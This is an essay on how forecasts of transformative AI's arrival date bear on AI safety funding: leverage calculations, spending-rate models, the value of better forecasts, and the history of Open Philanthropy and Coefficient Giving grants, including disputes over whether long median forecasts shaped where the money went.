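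Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, described forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth that differed by a factor of a thousand or more, even though the forecasters had heard one another's arguments. Cotra replied that the two sides extrapolated from different periods of economic history, and that each had an explanation for why the other kept making the same mistake. When he asked what evidence might help, she suggested measuring whether AI was already speeding up software development and AI research.

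The forecasting contests support her preference for measurement. At the start of the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Many of them apparently did not know that Minerva had just scored 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's published results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The same people had barely changed their minds in response to months of argument about the dangers of AI.

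A model can do well on a benchmark and still be of little help at work. METR compared how quickly software developers finished tasks with and without AI, and found that AI slowed them down, even though models were already scoring well on programming tests. Cotra did not expect that result to last, but she valued the trial as a check on benchmark scores. A benchmark also stops being informative once the best models can do nearly everything in it. MATH went from seeming pointless to being mostly solved in about two years, and METR had to introduce harder tasks in 2026. Funders of measurement therefore have to keep paying for new tests.

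## Should a funder plan for the median date or for early arrival?

A funder who gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving early may be right to give that case much more than 20% of its attention. Each grant counts for more if AI arrives soon, because few other people will have spent money or years on making it safe. If it arrives late, governments, companies and other donors will have had decades to do much of the same work. People in the field use "leverage" to mean how much good an effort does if AI arrives at a particular time.

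The FTX Future Fund gave a 20% chance of AI arriving by 2043, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts now give roughly the same chance for 2039. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 20%, and a grant does 5 units of good if AI arrives early and 1 unit if it arrives late. The early case adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit to the grant's expected value, and the late case adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Early arrival therefore accounts for 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56%, of the expected value. If the chance of early arrival rises to 35%, its share rises to 73%.

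For a chance *p* and a leverage ratio *L*, the share is

*pL* ÷ (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

Leverage simply multiplies the odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and fivefold leverage turns them into 5 to 4.

The best way to split a budget between early and late arrival depends on how quickly returns diminish, as well as on each case's share of the value. Suppose some projects help only if AI comes early and others only if it comes late, and each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of good. The best split is then 56% for the early case and 44% for the late one, the same as the split of the value. If returns did not diminish, the whole budget should go to the early case. Many real grants help somewhat in both cases, so the choice is usually less stark.

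### How much the median matters

The leverage argument suggests that a funder need not worry much about the median, but this depends on the shape of the timeline. Ana, who in 2020 thought AI equally likely to arrive in any year, and Ben, who expected it within a decade or so of a particular date, would react very differently to a new median. With fivefold leverage for arrival by 2035, that case would carry these shares of the value:

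| Median date | Ana (constant yearly chance) | Ben (bell curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 77% | 69% |
| 2050 | 67% | 26% |
| 2060 | 60% | 3% |

Ana's median can move by ten years with only a moderate change to her plan. If Ben's moves from 2050 to 2040, he should switch from mostly preparing for late arrival to mostly preparing for early arrival. Cotra's forecasts fall somewhere between the two. Early arrival accounts for 52% of the value under her best guess of an 18% chance by 2036, and 80% under her aggressive forecast, which has a median only ten years earlier.

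### Estimating leverage

Nobody has measured leverage, and the figure of five is only an illustration. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo set out considerations on both sides in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*. One reason he gave to plan for early arrival was that people worried about safety already worked at the companies likely to build transformative AI if it came soon. If it came later, a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it instead.

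Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, is the most detailed recent attempt to answer this question. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and includes a consideration that the simple argument omits. Preventing AI takeover is worth only as much as the future it saves, and the value of that future may depend on when full automation arrives.

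Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a very good future, assuming AI does not take over. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that those people later avoid serious mistakes in reflecting on their values or bargaining with others.

| AI research automated by | Taylor | MacAskill |
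|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16.) Both thought that sudden progress would make a seizure of power more likely in the 2027 case, and that China would be more likely to lead in the 2045 case, which they considered worse. On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 30–50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Adjusting for this would cut fivefold leverage to between threefold and fourfold, and the early share in the 20% example from 56% to between 45% and 49%.

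Taylor and MacAskill did not trust their numbers much, and wrote that on another day they might have ranked the 2027 case highest. They put more weight on the general point that the value of the future saved matters as well as the reduction in risk. They advised experienced researchers who can start work immediately to concentrate on early arrival, and funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

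### When early arrival deserves less weight

When time is short, money helps less than skilled people do. A funder that expects AI research to be automated within two years cannot train new researchers in time, and existing groups can absorb only a limited amount of money. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in such a short period. If early arrival halved the value of a grant instead of multiplying it by five, a 20% chance of early arrival would account for only 11% of the grant's expected value.

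Some of the best work takes ten years or more to produce results. Recruiting high school students, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building up AI safety research in China all do much more good if AI arrives late. A funder cannot always postpone this work until AI's arrival date becomes clearer, because by then it may be too late to start.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even an unfinished line of research could guide AI systems that later take over the work. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. A long research programme could therefore still be worth funding if AI arrives early. The case is weaker for training officials or building trust in a new institute, because that work is much harder for AI to take over partway through.

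Preparing for early arrival may waste less if the funder is wrong about the date. A commenter on the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* expected work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI came late, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI came early. For example, a team that learns to test today's models for dangerous abilities will still have skilled staff in 2040, but a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 cannot help much in 2027.

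A funder can also run out of good projects. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund because it expects much more money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. If this is right, another dollar for an established group may have little effect even if AI comes soon, and the shortage is of people who can start new groups.

Leverage also depends on what other funders do. If they all concentrate on early arrival because few people have prepared for it, it becomes less neglected, and preparing for late arrival becomes relatively more valuable.

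### Good decisions from poor predictions

In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Holden Karnofsky argued that a poor forecast does not prove the decisions made alongside it were poor. He compared a funder to a trader, who must decide whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk but doesn't need to work out the probability of every future price. Forecasting takes a lot of work, so he tried to do only as much as a good decision required.

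Karnofsky thought that any chance of AGI by 2036 between 10% and 50% was enough to justify urgent action. He wrote that from 2016 to 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. This method doesn't require an accurate median, whether or not Open Philanthropy's grants followed from it.

Karnofsky also argued that people with better forecasts had often given worse advice. Many of those who expected AGI soonest wanted more money for technical research and less for policy. Some wanted to give away as much money as possible, an attitude he called "pushing on a string" and would still reject if AGI were a year away. He was defending his own record, but these were disagreements about which grants work, and a more accurate forecast would not have settled them.

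Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a funder's central belief affects its choices regardless of what it says about less likely outcomes. He imagined passengers on a sinking ship who are just starting to heed a warning when a man in an expensive suit stands up and says his analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking within the week. The passengers relax, even though his statement is technically a warning.

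Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about grants. He thought a funder who tells researchers that AGI is probably decades away, but offers money just in case, will mostly get papers that do more harm than good. He blamed this partly on who gets funded and partly on researchers knowing what their funder wants to hear. Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety organisation, objected to the comparison with the ship. He replied that it would be fair only if the man in the suit were also one of the main people acting on the possibility that the ship would sink sooner.

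A funder can use the leverage formula to decide how much weight to give early arrival, but the formula cannot settle this dispute. Someone still has to imagine a world with early arrival in enough detail to choose projects for it, and a person who thinks early arrival unlikely may do this badly. A funder could reduce the problem by letting people who expect early arrival choose some of the grants.

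### Models of how fast to spend

Timelines also affect how much a funder should save. Before her work on biological anchors, Cotra estimated the value of Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", the least valuable grant it would ever make. She told Filan that a foundation should make any grant today that does more good than its last dollar would, and turn down the rest. The chance of early arrival lowers that bar, because the last dollar may be spent too late to help.

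Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a formal model of this choice in 2022. It uses the whole timeline. For each year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well, given what funders have achieved by then:

Pr(success) = Σ Pr(AGI arrives in year *t*) × Pr(success given preparedness in year *t*)

Preparedness depends on safety research and on influence over the companies building AI. Spending increases both, with diminishing returns, while unspent money earns interest. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success.

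Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI safety community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. In their model, the recommended rate was usually between 5% and 35%. If safety was a hard problem, the rate for the 2020s was about 35% a year with a median arrival date of 2030, and about 6.5% with a median of 2050. They recommended faster spending for every timeline they reported, but the recommended rate varied more than fivefold.

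For a problem of medium difficulty, the model's best spending plan was 12% better than spending a constant 4% a year when the median forecast for AI's arrival was 2050, 15% better when it was 2040 and 39% better when it was 2030. A ten-year error in the median therefore matters much more when AI is close.

The precise rates deserve little trust. A reviewer found that the value of saving money for a last-minute effort depended on whether the model counted in dollars or millions of dollars, which should make no difference. Cook replied that the main results assumed no last-minute spending. The model also treats all funders as one, which leaves out how they might react to each other, and assumes there are always more projects to fund, though slightly worse ones. It handles safety research by outsiders poorly, although the growth of such research is a large part of the argument for leverage.

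### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a funder has $100 million and must spend it all on either quick projects or slow ones. Each million does 5 units of good if spent on quick projects and AI comes early, or 1 unit if spent on slow projects and AI comes late. Otherwise it does no good. With a 20% chance of early arrival, quick projects have an expected value of 100 units and slow ones 80. Slow projects are better only if the chance of early arrival is below one in six.

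The funder can first commission a study, which is equally likely to report either of two probabilities:

| Chance before the study | Chance after the study | Expected value without the study | Expected value with the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% or 22% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 10% or 30% | 100 | 120 |
| 35% | 25% or 45% | 175 | 175 |

In the second row, the funder would switch to slow projects if the study reported 10%, so the study would be worth up to about $17 million. The study in the third row changes the probability by just as much but is worth nothing, because the funder would choose quick projects either way. If returns diminished enough that the funder split the money between quick and slow projects, all three studies would be worth something, because each would change the best split.

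This assumes the studies are accurate. The superforecasters' inputs would have moved Cotra's median to about 2090, so a funder who trusted those inputs might have done better with no study.

Cotra described such a threshold to Filan in 2021. Open Philanthropy cared most about whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the "tens of percent", of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the foundation would put more money into AI risk. It could also fund more specific work, because it would have a good idea of which institutions would build the technology and how.

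Cotra would have expected Open Philanthropy's priorities to change more if she had found no plausible route to transformative AI within 30 years. The foundation would have become more interested in high school students, long-term influence on political parties and broad education in careful reasoning. It would have talked less about AI and sought out people whose children might become AI researchers. Her report instead supported the bet the foundation had already made, so it had less effect than it might have, but the foundation could not have known that in advance.

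More research on leverage could be as valuable as more research on dates. Doubling the leverage ratio changes the early share exactly as much as doubling the odds of early arrival does, and researchers have studied leverage far less.

### Do funders pay too much for forecasts?

In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting of all kinds. Other causes had results such as hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria, he wrote, but he knew of hardly any decision that forecasting had clearly improved. He also thought it telling that most of the money had gone to platforms and tools and little to forecasts on important questions.

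A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* had earlier called the visible impact of two funded platforms, Metaculus and INFER, underwhelming for the money. Sempere (2023) gave a possible reason in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. Modern forecasting grew out of attempts to improve American intelligence reports, which informed officials' decisions, but few AI questions have been tied to a particular decision. Sempere often found it more useful for forecasters to study a subject in depth and write a report that included predictions.

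Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to Abramovitch in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. He argued that even a small improvement in how people spend billions of dollars on AI policy would justify spending a small share of that money on forecasting. He also admitted that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI, and that it would be far more helpful to identify which forecasters to trust.

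Rosenberg's best public example is the persuasion tournament of 2022. Its forecasters expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects did not depend on how fast that happened. Rosenberg says this helped inspire Open Philanthropy's call for better benchmarks, on which the foundation later spent about $25 million. If he is right, a tournament with some very poor forecasts still led to a useful decision, because the funder learned which measurements would not resolve those disagreements.

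Critics in the comments replied that influencing a decision does not necessarily improve it. One suspected that the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger had made AI companies' policies worse. Another noted that nearly all of Rosenberg's examples concerned AI, and concluded that forecasting should compete for money with other AI safety work, a higher standard than it had faced before. Rosenberg broadly accepted that comparison.

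The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, argued in *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* that people should spend less time discussing dates and choose work that makes sense on any timeline. A commenter agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought a narrower range of dates would still improve many decisions.

Coefficient Giving has asked for forecasts that can guide action, and it prefers conditional ones, such as how far emissions would fall under a particular carbon tax. By contrast, it says, a rise in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45% to 60% matters to millions of people but gives most of them no reason to act differently. For an AI safety funder, a useful conditional forecast would estimate how much a particular grant would reduce the danger if AI arrived in 2028, and how much if it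 arrived in 2040.

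## Did the forecasts decide where the money went?

Open Philanthropy ranked AI so high among its causes partly because Karnofsky thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He reached that view in 2016, before the foundation commissioned any report on the question. The later reports came close enough to his estimate that the ranking didn't change. For years, a shortage of staff and grantees limited spending more visibly than any forecast did. Shorter timelines have clearly raised spending only since 2025, and the people who made that decision cite AI progress itself more than any commissioned forecast.

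### The estimate of 2016

Karnofsky published his estimate in May 2016, in the essay that defined transformative AI. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without this estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but he would not have ranked it as highly as he planned to that year.

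The three friends who advised him were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Karnofsky warned that they were early in their careers and did not represent the field, but he could go through recent results with them in detail and list the technical problems that remained. He also looked at the best survey he knew, by Müller and Bostrom. For one group of researchers surveyed, the median year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky put much less weight on the survey than on his advisers, but it supported the same claim, so a funder who trusted surveys could have made the same decision without the advisers.

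Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that the estimate was an "important plank" in the case for making AI a cause and for giving it extra attention from the foundation's senior generalists. Open Philanthropy had only a few generalists in its early years, so their time was a large commitment in itself. Cotra also said that Karnofsky had meant "at least 10%" as a cautious figure, and that several colleagues' best guesses were higher than the 12–15% she later reached. The funding decisions were therefore probably based on a somewhat higher estimate than the published one.

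### The budget question of 2018–19

By 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to increase its annual giving a great deal and had to choose which causes would get most of the increase. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the foundation no longer wanted to rely so much on deference and on Karnofsky's earlier conversations. She said AI timelines seemed basically the most urgent of all the factual questions that could affect the budget.

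Unlike most forecasts, this one was written when a budget decision was pending, and it had a reader who could act on it. Cotra finished an internal draft in November 2019, and at first she wrote mostly for herself and Karnofsky. She said that long reports at the foundation often had few readers apart from the author's manager and the people making the decision.

Before Cotra began the work, she would have guessed that transformative AI had a 20–25% chance of arriving by 2036. By the interview, her estimate was 12–15%, slightly below the 18% in her draft. The work had moved her toward later dates, although she said it also made the prospect feel more real and more frightening. Her new estimate was still above Karnofsky's 10%, so a foundation that had ranked AI based on a probability of "at least 10%" had no reason to change the ranking. A result of 2% would have tested whether the forecast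 could change the budget.

### The value of the last dollar

In *AMA* (Cotra, 2021), an online question session held in February 2021, a questioner doubted that moving everyone's forecast from 2050 to 2032 would change much. The questioner, whose own median was about 2032, argued that people choose their work mainly by how tractable and neglected it is and how well it suits them. Cotra replied that the difference would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that colleagues were working on projects that could convince them of much earlier dates.

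Karnofsky later said that any chance between 10% and 50% by 2036 was enough for urgent action. This is consistent with her view, because a median of 2032 means more than a 50% chance by 2036, which is outside his range. By his account, research on timelines could have changed the foundation's course only by moving the probability above or below that range, which Cotra's report did not do. Davidson's 8% was just below the lower end, but it concerned AGI, and he offered it as a starting point for readers to adjust.

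Cotra was also estimating the value of the last dollar, the bar that the foundation's other grants had to beat. She first asked whether the programme for the long-term future could usefully spend the entire fortune. Global health clearly could, because the charity GiveDirectly gives cash to people about 100 times poorer than the average American, and there are so many of them that the last billion dollars would do about as much good as the first. Cotra looked for a way to reduce the risk of human extinction that could absorb as much money. She chose biosecurity, because laboratories and vaccine factories can use large sums, while AI safety was still a small field that mostly needed people to think.

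The money would go to broad vaccines, rapid detection and stockpiles, so that the world could respond to a new virus in weeks instead of many months. Cotra assumed that the world would eventually gain this ability anyway. If grants brought it forward from 2041 to 2040, they would eliminate part of one year's risk from engineered or natural pandemics.

Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk gave about $200 trillion per world saved. Nobody could spend that much, but at the same rate $20 billion would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Cotra thought that rate was good value, comparable to everyone on Earth working for about 18 months to save the world.

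Cotra meant the figure as a lower bound, since she expected work on AI risk to do more good per dollar. The figure did not depend on when AI would arrive. It also did not change Open Philanthropy's near-term spending, because the foundation was already trying to fund every good project it could find for the long-term future and was finding far fewer than it wanted. By early 2021 Cotra was starting a similar estimate for AI, which would divide the money among ten possible projects and aim for a best guess instead of a lower bound.

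The arrival date matters much more in a calculation about AI. Cotra expected the best opportunities to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, funders would know too little about the technology, and after it they would be competing with a great deal of money from other funders. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, the window runs from 2040 to 2045, so a funder in 2021 should save. If it arrives in 2032, the window runs from 2022 to 2027. A late median forecast could have slowed spending, but only if the foundation had good AI grants to postpone, and Cotra said it was short of them.

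### Dates of forecasts and grants

Setting the forecasts beside the grants at least shows which came first.

| Date | Forecasting | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky gives at least 10% within 20 years | AI becomes a major priority |
| 2017 | – | OpenAI receives $30 million over three years |
| Early 2019 | The foundation wants better timelines for its budget | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology receives $55 million over five years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $2.7 million over two |
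| November 2019 | Cotra has an internal draft | – |
| September 2020 | Cotra's draft becomes public, with a median of 2050 | At least 17 grants related to AI governance during the year |
| March 2021 | Davidson publishes "semi-informative priors" | – |
| 2022 | Cotra moves her median to about 2040 | – |
| 2024 | – | $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | – | $351 million |
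| 2026 | – | On track for more than $1 billion |

The totals for 2024 to 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They start more than three years after Cotra released her draft, so they cannot show whether spending changed when the draft came out.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, lists 37 grants that the foundation made at least partly to improve how governments and companies handle AI. It made one in 2015, four in 2016, six in 2017, seven in 2018, two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. The number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money, since one of the two in 2019 was the $55 million for the new centre at Georgetown. The jump in 2020, just after Cotra finished her internal draft, is therefore weak evidence that the draft increased spending. The foundation attributed changes in its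 annual spending to the staff time available and especially to the opportunities it happened to find.

Reports written later cannot have influenced the grants of 2017 and early 2019, but the 2016 estimate may have. It is rarely possible to tell from a grant alone what its funder believed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter considered three possible explanations for the OpenAI grant: the foundation expected AI to take a long time, it expected AI soon and believed what Sam Altman was telling it, or its reasons had nothing to do with timelines. The grant is compatible with all three. The commenter thought that learning the answer would hardly matter now, but it would matter to anyone trying to judge the influence of forecasts.

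The later dates are a little more informative. An engineer who had worked on Davidson's 2023 model recalled in the same discussion that its basic version existed by December 2021, and Cotra moved her own median earlier in 2022. Yet Open Philanthropy gave only about $50 million for technical safety research in 2024, an amount it soon judged too small. Spending may have risen somewhat in between, but the research team's earlier median evidently did not lead to the kind of expansion that began in 2025.

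### The argument of December 2025

Yudkowsky started a discussion in December 2025 by claiming that badly founded beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's money. In his view, the foundation had believed that AGI was about 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%. He asked insiders whether anyone who expected AGI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. He would not accept examples of staff disagreeing among themselves, or public statements that allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, as an answer.

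His own evidence was his recollection of a conversation in which staff told him in person that Cotra's report on timelines and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI, which put the danger at about 5%, represented the foundation's view. He wrote that they also told him views of this kind would govern the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's chances of funding. He did not name the staff or date the conversation. Carlsmith's draft dates from 2021, so the conversation probably took place then or later and cannot explain earlier grants.

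Open Philanthropy also had other worries about the institute. A commenter recalled that the foundation had once considered giving it between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and had chosen the lowest amount because of the signal that would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed the institute as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. If so, a different median forecast might not have helped the institute much.

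Karnofsky pointed out that he had planned for timelines of ten, five and three years, and wrote that finding the best grants for especially short timelines had been very important to him. He did not dispute that his median forecast for transformative AI, about 2060, had been too late, though in November 2021 he could have sympathised with someone who gave it a 40–50% chance of arriving by 2036. By the time of the discussion, he thought it would more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

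Buck Shlegeris had the sense that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at worlds where AI arrived within 30 years and the danger was above 10%. Many staff thought those worlds were easier to influence, and many also thought they were likely. He wrote that the foundation's AI grants would have been very different if it had simply done whatever was best for worlds where AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which the foundation funds, and he acknowledged giving evidence for only some of his claims.

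A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, another grantee, partly agreed with Yudkowsky. They thought it was reasonable to summarize the foundation's beliefs in about 2020 as a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But they doubted that these beliefs much affected grants for technical research, because people nearly always want to act on the possibility of shorter timelines and higher risk.

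So Yudkowsky may be right about what the foundation believed but wrong about how it used that belief. Funders can think early arrival is unlikely and still direct most of their money at it, often because they expect the money to have more leverage in that case. But Shlegeris's 30-year cutoff is generous. Counted from 2020, it runs to 2050, and almost any grant made in 2020 would produce results before then. The foundation could have aimed nearly all its money at arrival before 2050 while doing very little to prepare for arrival in 2027.

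Everyone quoted here had a stake in the answer. Karnofsky was defending his own record, Shlegeris and the former researcher had worked for grantees, and Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money than it got. Karnofsky's 2016 essay was the only document anyone quoted to support the claim about Open Philanthropy's AI grants as a whole. Internal records of when each grant was supposed to produce results, and what that assumed about AI, would be much better evidence than recollections from up to nine years later.

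### The split between causes

The case that forecasts influenced funding is strongest here, because Karnofsky wrote at the time that his estimate affected how highly he ranked AI. Later research could confirm or undermine that ranking, but it could not establish what share of the budget a given probability justified.

Cotra described one attempt to let forecasts move money between worldviews, which she called "fairness agreements". Each of three worldviews is treated as a person who receives a third of the money before learning anything about the world. The person concerned with the long-term future would agree to give up money if extinction proved very unlikely, in return for a larger share if it proved a serious danger. A forecast of early and dangerous AI would then move money toward AI safety. Cotra found the idea compelling but did not want to put much of the money under such agreements.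 To apply them, someone has to decide how much danger the imaginary people should have expected before they learned about the world, and she knew of no convincing way to do that.

Technical AI safety, security and field-building received about a quarter of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2024 and about a third in 2025. The total grew by over 50% between the two years, to more than $1 billion. Coefficient Giving has not had to shrink its other programmes to fund the increase for AI, and it also plans to give significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026.

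The foundation also funded AI safety for years while one of its leaders, Berger, doubted the case for it. He spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. Under worldview diversification, the foundation could fund this work even if he did not share their timelines.

The FTX Future Fund promised to tie its grants more directly to forecasts and talked of redirecting hundreds of millions of dollars. It collapsed before anyone could see whether it would keep that promise.

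### The pace of spending

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy concluded that it had been too slow to expand its spending on technical AI safety. It blamed disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants and trouble hiring senior people, including a failed search for an outside expert to lead the programme. It also admitted that it had been slow to see how progress in AI was making such research more valuable. Staff had recognised early that protecting AI models from theft was important, but in recent years nobody at the foundation had been clearly responsible for that work.

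These explanations are consistent with what the foundation's staff had been writing for years. In 2021, Cotra explained that grantmakers avoided assessing many early-career people because each assessment could take a lot of work for a small grant. They preferred to find senior researchers who could supervise others, but there were few.

The reasons in the 2024 review do not include a belief that AI is far off. But how quickly someone expects AI to improve affects how soon they expect experiments on AI models to become useful. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that he had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. This is the best evidence for a weaker version of Yudkowsky's charge. An expectation of slower progress may well have delayed spending, even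 if nobody took it from Cotra's spreadsheet.

At the start of 2025, Open Philanthropy called it a "central (and open) question" whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. It has plainly decided to since then. Technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might focus on starting new organisations that could grow later. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

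The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives two main reasons for moving quickly. One is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The other is that a wave of new donors may be coming, and organisations that hire and plan now can use the new money well.

Biosecurity grants grew fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the part of 2026 covered by the announcement, while AI commitments are on course to grow sixfold. Some of the worry about pandemics comes from AI, so shorter AI timelines may have raised both kinds of funding. But Good Ventures also wants to give faster in general, which would have increased AI grants even if nobody had changed their forecast.

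Commissioned forecasts had little to do with the change of mind, according to the foundation's leaders. The head of grantmaking credits rapid gains in AI's abilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue of AI companies and daily experience of using AI. Berger, the chief executive, points to METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Epoch is a grantee, so research that the foundation paid for did help persuade Berger, but that research measured current AI and did not predict a date.

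Coefficient Giving has also removed some obstacles that used to slow it down. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, the foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff time is still the main limit on growth, and the foundation is hiring aggressively.

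This makes the older explanation less convincing. If a sense of urgency could simplify approvals in 2026, it could presumably have done so in 2021, so staff time may have been short partly because there seemed to be no great hurry. Urgency would not have solved every problem, though. Coefficient Giving says safety experiments became easier as AI improved, and nobody in 2021 could have run them on 2025 models.

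### The choice of work

Forecasts seem to have mattered least to the choice of projects, at least in the first decade. For AI policy grants, the greater problem was that a successful project might do harm. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40. The other has the same chance of doing that good but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which lowers its expected value to 20.

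The foundation could not have told which kind of grant it was looking at just by knowing when AI would arrive. According to Berger and Oehlsen, it responded to this uncertainty by favouring training and research, and by deliberately funding groups that disagreed with one another about what the risks were and how to reduce them.

For example, the first grant to MATS, a training programme, came early enough to be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. MATS received the $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students, and its first class had five fellows. It now trains more than 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

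The influence of a long median forecast might be easier to find in public advocacy, since a foundation that expected AI in 2050 had less reason to fund public warnings in 2020. The former researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI did not know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund such work, but remembered few projects that were ready for funding at the time.

Planning for short timelines may also never have been routine. Karnofsky worked on the question until 2022, and in 2024 Cotra began planning for timelines of a few years. Coefficient Giving set up a team for it only in 2025, under Claire Zabel. Perhaps Karnofsky's answers had gone out of date, or perhaps nobody had continued the planning after he stopped overseeing the AI work. His account is good evidence of what he thought about, but weaker evidence of what the grantmakers below him did.

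Coefficient Giving still does not base all its grants on transformative AI arriving early. Its other AI teams spread their grants across different possible timelines, and the head of grantmaking thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI came late. Some of the largest commitments of 2026 run for several years. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three, of which the $22.7 million grant in October appears to be the first year's share. The foundation's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, will help Geoffrey Irving start Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. A funder who was certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2028 might have given more of that money to teams already at work.

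## Did long medians sustain themselves?

Funding could also have influenced the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten put Open Philanthropy's fortune at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. When an analyst at such a funder gives a median of 2050, people who want grants, jobs or a respectable opinion have reasons to repeat it that are unrelated to the evidence about brains or computer chips.

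The evidence supports only a weak version of this suspicion. Many people deferred to Cotra, and some insiders kept their short timelines private. But researchers and forecasters with few ties to Open Philanthropy mostly gave later dates than its staff did, so the funder's influence is unlikely to be the main reason long medians were common.

### What the claim predicts

The claim is that medians near 2050 lasted partly because the evidence supported them and partly because a major funder held them. It implies that if an unknown academic had written Cotra's report, fewer people would have adopted its date, or they would have dropped it sooner. Nobody can test this directly, but the funder could have had this effect in several ways, each of which should have left traces.

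| Route | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Deference to a respected source | People name the funder's analysts as the reason for their dates, and change the dates when the analysts do |
| Conformity by grantees | Grantees give later dates than similar researchers with other income, and later dates in public than in private |
| Selection by prizes and contracts | Good arguments for early dates win less often than equally good arguments for late ones |
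| Counting linked forecasts as separate | People grow more confident with each new report, although the reports share inputs |

Copying spreads a date, but the date becomes harder to shift only if the funder, or someone the funder listens to, mistakes the copies for confirmation.

### Who deferred to whom

The best data on deference come from a survey of 91 EA Forum and LessWrong users in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT launched. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents named themselves and Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Clarke had expected more people to name Metaculus or Grace's surveys of researchers.

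The true amount of deference was probably higher. One respondent later thought they had probably claimed an independent view when they had mostly absorbed the views of people around them, including Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years. But the respondents were volunteers who answered a forum post about deference, so they may not represent even other users of the forums.

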